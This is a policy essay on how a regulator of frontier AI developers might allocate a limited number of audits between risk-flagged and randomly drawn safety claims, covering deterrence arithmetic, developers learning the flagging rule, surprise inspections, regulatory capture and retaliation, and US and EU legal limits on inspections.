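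The easiest trigger for an audit is an inconsistency or gap in the submission, since finding one takes only a careful reader. The Commission used a version of this method in August, when it sent copyright questions to companies that, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The method is good at catching careless developers, but a careful liar will submit a consistent report. The regulator may also spend its time on small companies that can't afford good editors.

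With a fixed schedule, regulators audit every company in turn, even those nobody suspects. But companies can fix or hide problems before the audit, and yearly audits aren't timed to model releases.

### Forty claims and ten audits

Suppose a regulator receives 40 claims a year and can audit ten. Its risk score flags eight of the claims. If it audits all eight and picks two of the other 32 at random, each unflagged claim has a 6.25% chance of an audit. That is below the 10.4% needed to deter a false claim worth $100 million to the developer when the fine is $1.2 billion and audits detect 80% of false claims.

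If the regulator reserves four random audits for the unflagged claims, each unflagged claim's chance of being audited rises to 12.5%, and the regulator can still audit six of the eight flagged claims. Three random audits would not be enough, since the chance would be only 9.4%.

Audits of flagged claims are useful mainly for finding honest mistakes, which fines don't prevent. To see the downside of the reserve, suppose six of the 40 claims contain honest mistakes, four among the flagged claims and two among the rest. Suppose audits detect 80% of these mistakes too. If the flags were useless, the six mistakes would be spread evenly over all 40 claims.

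| Plan | Chance of audit if unflagged | Expected fine for an unflagged lie | Mistakes found, good flags | Mistakes found, useless flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 flagged, 2 random | 6.25% | $60 million | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 flagged, 3 random | 9.4% | $90 million | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 flagged, 4 random | 12.5% | $120 million | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 drawn from all 40 | 25% | $240 million | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With good flags, the reserve of four means that about two more mistakes go undetected every three years, but it makes lying unprofitable. If the flags are useless, the reserve doesn't reduce the number of mistakes found, and a plain lottery over all 40 claims is the best plan because it finds just as many mistakes and deters lying most. If flagged audits find problems no more often than random ones over several years, the regulator should rebuild the score or drop it.

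The answer also depends heavily on how often audits detect false claims. If an audit detects a false claim only 40% of the time, each unflagged claim needs a 20.8% chance of being audited. That takes seven random audits, which leaves three for the eight flagged claims.

Some regulators won't have the resources for four random audits. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) models a tax authority on a limited budget and finds that it should audit each class of taxpayers either at the lowest rate that deters false reports or not at all. By this logic, two random audits spread over 32 claims would deter almost no false claims. The regulator should announce that it will draw both audits from the 19 claims with the most serious consequences, which gives each of them a 10.5% chance of being audited, and none from the other 13.

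This advice is less convincing when developers differ in what they stand to gain or lose. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models people who can cheat on a scoring system and lose different amounts if caught. In the model, a uniform audit rate deters those with the most to lose but not the rest. Even a rate of 6.25% would deter lies worth less than $60 million.

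If the regulator finishes its four random audits by June, claims submitted in the second half of the year face no random audits. It could instead give each unflagged claim a 12.5% chance of being audited when it arrives. The number of random audits would then vary, and in about one year in ten there would be seven or more, so the regulator would need some spare capacity.

### When developers learn the scoring rule

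Developers will gradually learn what gets a claim flagged, since they see which of their own claims officials audit and can share this information through law firms they have in common. A developer that plans to lie will then write its submission to avoid a flag. Under the plan with only two random audits, it would gain $100 million against an expected fine of $60 million, while the reserve of four random audits makes the same lie unprofitable.

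If everyone learns the rule, no claims will be flagged, and the four random audits will have to cover all 40. Each claim will then have a 10% chance of being audited and an expected fine of $96 million, which is slightly too low. The regulator should make the six unused audits random too, which would raise the chance to 25%. A law that sets a minimum for random audits should state it as a share of the unflagged claims, not as a number of audits.

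Keeping the rule secret helps only for a while. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI developers competing on public tests whose exact scoring weights were hidden. The developers started with a rough idea of the weights and refined it each round by comparing their results with what they had expected. Withholding the test questions and weights narrowed the gap between scores and what users got from the models on most tests, but widened it on a few. The researchers offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and because they built the learning into it, it isn't evidence that real developers would learn as quickly.

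A better defence is to choose risk factors that are hard to fake. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's examples, a loan is worth 1, and an applicant can either earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who gets the loan. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of lying is 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%.

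If the regulator's score gives credit for spending two weeks trying to draw out a model's best performance, a developer can report two weeks without doing the work. The regulator should therefore check the computing records or give no credit. Credit for letting an outside tester examine the model is safer, because the regulator can call the tester to confirm it. Developers who learn a rule like that can benefit from it only by doing what the regulator wants.

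### Notice, and audits before or after release

A regulator can publish its audit rate while keeping secret which claims it has drawn. Whether it should also arrive without warning depends on how quickly the company could hide what the regulator wants to check. In a 1978 case about workplace inspections, the US government argued that some hazards are structural and can't be hidden quickly, but that companies can fix or disguise many smaller ones before an inspector returns. Larkmoor couldn't quickly hide its model's knowledge of biology, but its managers could stop staff from using an untested model for a day.

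Surprise visits are therefore most useful for checking security, access to internal models and the completeness of logs. Both sides have to prepare for tests of a model, and an examiner who arrived unannounced would probably have to wait days for an account. The regulator can announce a test without saying which claim it concerns, and order the developer to preserve all its records from that moment. In the EU, the developer always knows that a test is coming, because the Commission has to ask for access.

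An audit before release can prevent irreversible harm, such as the publication of dangerous model weights, but it delays the release if the developer has to wait for the result. If an audit takes six weeks, the plan with four random audits would cause an average delay of five days for an unflagged claim and four and a half weeks for a flagged one. An audit after release causes no delay and can draw on records of real use, which are often better evidence than tests.

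The two kinds of audit in the example need different timing. A flagged audit is meant to find mistakes, so it should come before release if a mistake could cause irreversible harm. A random audit works mainly through the threat of a fine, so it can come later, as long as the logs still exist and the company can still pay. The EU leaves time for this, since the European Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach. Each formal step it takes, such as requesting documents, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. But a later fine can't make up for a catastrophe, so claims about the most dangerous capabilities should be audited before release even if nothing has flagged them.

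EU law makes it difficult to audit models before release. The European Commission's power to evaluate models relies on the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission can block a release in an emergency, but it might have no right to test the model first. It may be easier for the Commission to evaluate an update to a model already on the market, though nobody has tested this.

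### A power that nobody uses

A discretionary power is most likely to fail because officials don't use it. Before EU enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter to the Commission, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By early December, four months had passed with no known model evaluation.

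The Commission's record with its social media law, the Digital Services Act, offers some reassurance. It opened formal proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, then against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Lawfare argues that companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. The AI Office may not match that record, because the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

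Officials may also hold back for fear of political retaliation. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

### Capture by industry

A captured regulator, one that has come to serve the companies it oversees, might keep auditing but avoid the companies it favors. Such favoritism is hard to prove when officials choose the targets, because they can always say that other claims looked riskier.

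A lottery makes favouritism easier to detect. Suppose Larkmoor has seven unflagged claims in the pool of 32 every year. An honest draw of four has a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. The chance that honest draws pick none in five years is about half of one percent. If that happened, an outsider with the published totals would have good reason to ask who ran the draw. This check wouldn't reveal a deliberately gentle audit, so a second team would have to repeat some of the work to detect one.

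### Punishing a disfavoured firm

Discretion also lets a government target a company it dislikes, and the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows how hard it can be to tell whether it has done so. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

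In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held on 27 August that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed invoking a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The judge accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers.

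A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, about a designation under a different statute. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its policy views, and had reasonable worries that Claude might refuse a task in a critical system. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. The second designation remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), and Anthropic has challenged the ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

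The case was about buying software rather than regulating it, and no audit was involved, but it bears on audit powers for two reasons. First, a government could use audits to hurt a developer without finding anything wrong. If each audit held up a release for six weeks, auditing all seven of Larkmoor's claims one after another would cause 42 weeks of delay a year. Second, whichever court was right, other developers may decide to say less about what their models do badly. Anthropic argued in part that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a safety claim that a regulator would want to hear.

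### Legal limits on inspections

The US Constitution restricts surprise inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace safety inspector asked to search an electrical and plumbing business. The agency's selection process had picked the firm, and nobody had complained about it. The owner asked for a warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one if the owner refused entry.

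Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. The agency only has to show that the inspection follows reasonable standards set in advance, not that it suspects a violation. It can also apply without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. Ballotpedia's *Marshall v. Barlow's* quotes the court's objection to "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. According to a brief by the US Department of Justice, courts later accepted a random selection and a plan based on high injury rates as neutral grounds. An AI regulator could therefore probably get a warrant by using a lottery or a written risk score, while an official's hunch might not be enough.

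Employees may report what they see, and the government may use it, but under *Barlow's* these reports don't entitle inspectors to enter without a warrant. If Larkmoor refused entry, inspectors with a tip about its internal model would still have to go to a judge.

Closely regulated industries are an exception. The US Supreme Court has allowed warrantless inspections under some laws, including one for mines. But it has recognised only four such industries, which EFF, a digital rights group, lists as alcohol sales, gun sales, mining and automobile junkyards. The US Supreme Court (2015) refused to add hotels, partly because they pose no comparable risk to the public. A legislature could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, but *Barlow's* based the exception on a long tradition of government supervision, which AI lacks.

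In the hotel case, Los Angeles let police inspect guest registers on demand and arrest owners who refused. The court struck this down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to ask a neutral person to review the demand first. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little reads the ruling as covering most government inspection programmes. An American regulator that wanted Larkmoor's test logs would probably have to let the company challenge the demand before fining it for refusing.

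EU law relies more on limits written into the power itself. The Commission must have one of the two grounds in Article 92, give reasons when it requests access to a model, and weigh the developer's interests when it sets a deadline. It can extend the deadline if the developer asks and gives reasons. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

### Safeguards

Publishing the criteria for audits makes favouritism and harassment harder, but it also helps developers avoid being flagged. A reasonable compromise is to publish the factors and keep the weights and the draws secret. The Commission has already published one criterion. Companies that signed its Code of Practice can expect more trust, while the others can expect more information requests. Lawfare points out that this gives Meta, which hasn't signed, a choice between joining and facing heavier scrutiny. Meta has little basis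 for complaining that it is being singled out, since the rule applies to every company, though signing a code is weaker evidence of safety than a good audit.

Officials should write down their reasons for each audit before it starts, because a justification written afterwards is worth much less, as the four-page memorandum shows. Full reasons might expose a whistleblower or the scoring rule, so the company could receive a short version while a judge receives the complete one. For a random audit, officials need only record the draw.

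A minimum audit rate prevents the power from falling out of use. In the example, a duty to audit at least 11% of unflagged claims would produce four random audits a year. A limit on audits per developer would protect an unpopular company from being singled out. Officials could exceed the limit only after an incident or a credible tip. It should be high, because the largest developers may deserve most of the attention.

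An annual report to the legislature could list the claims received, the audits carried out under each trigger and for each developer, and how often each kind of audit found a problem. Legislators could then see whether the flags work and whether the lottery looks fair. With only 40 claims, these figures would reveal a lot about individual companies, so some might have to be published a year late. Someone also needs to read the report, or officials may neglect it, as California's utility commission neglected to send its audit results to the tax board.

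Courts are the last safeguard, but they are slow. Anthropic obtained a temporary order on 26 March, 27 days after the first action against it (Good Morning America's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation for Anthropic* (2026)). The full ruling took another five months. A dispute over access to a model would need an answer within days, perhaps from a judge with security clearance. Otherwise, a developer could sue just to release the model before the court rules. The EU has removed one incentive to sue for delay. The time limit for imposing a fine stops running while a case is before the Court of Justice, so a company can't escape the fine by prolonging the lawsuit.
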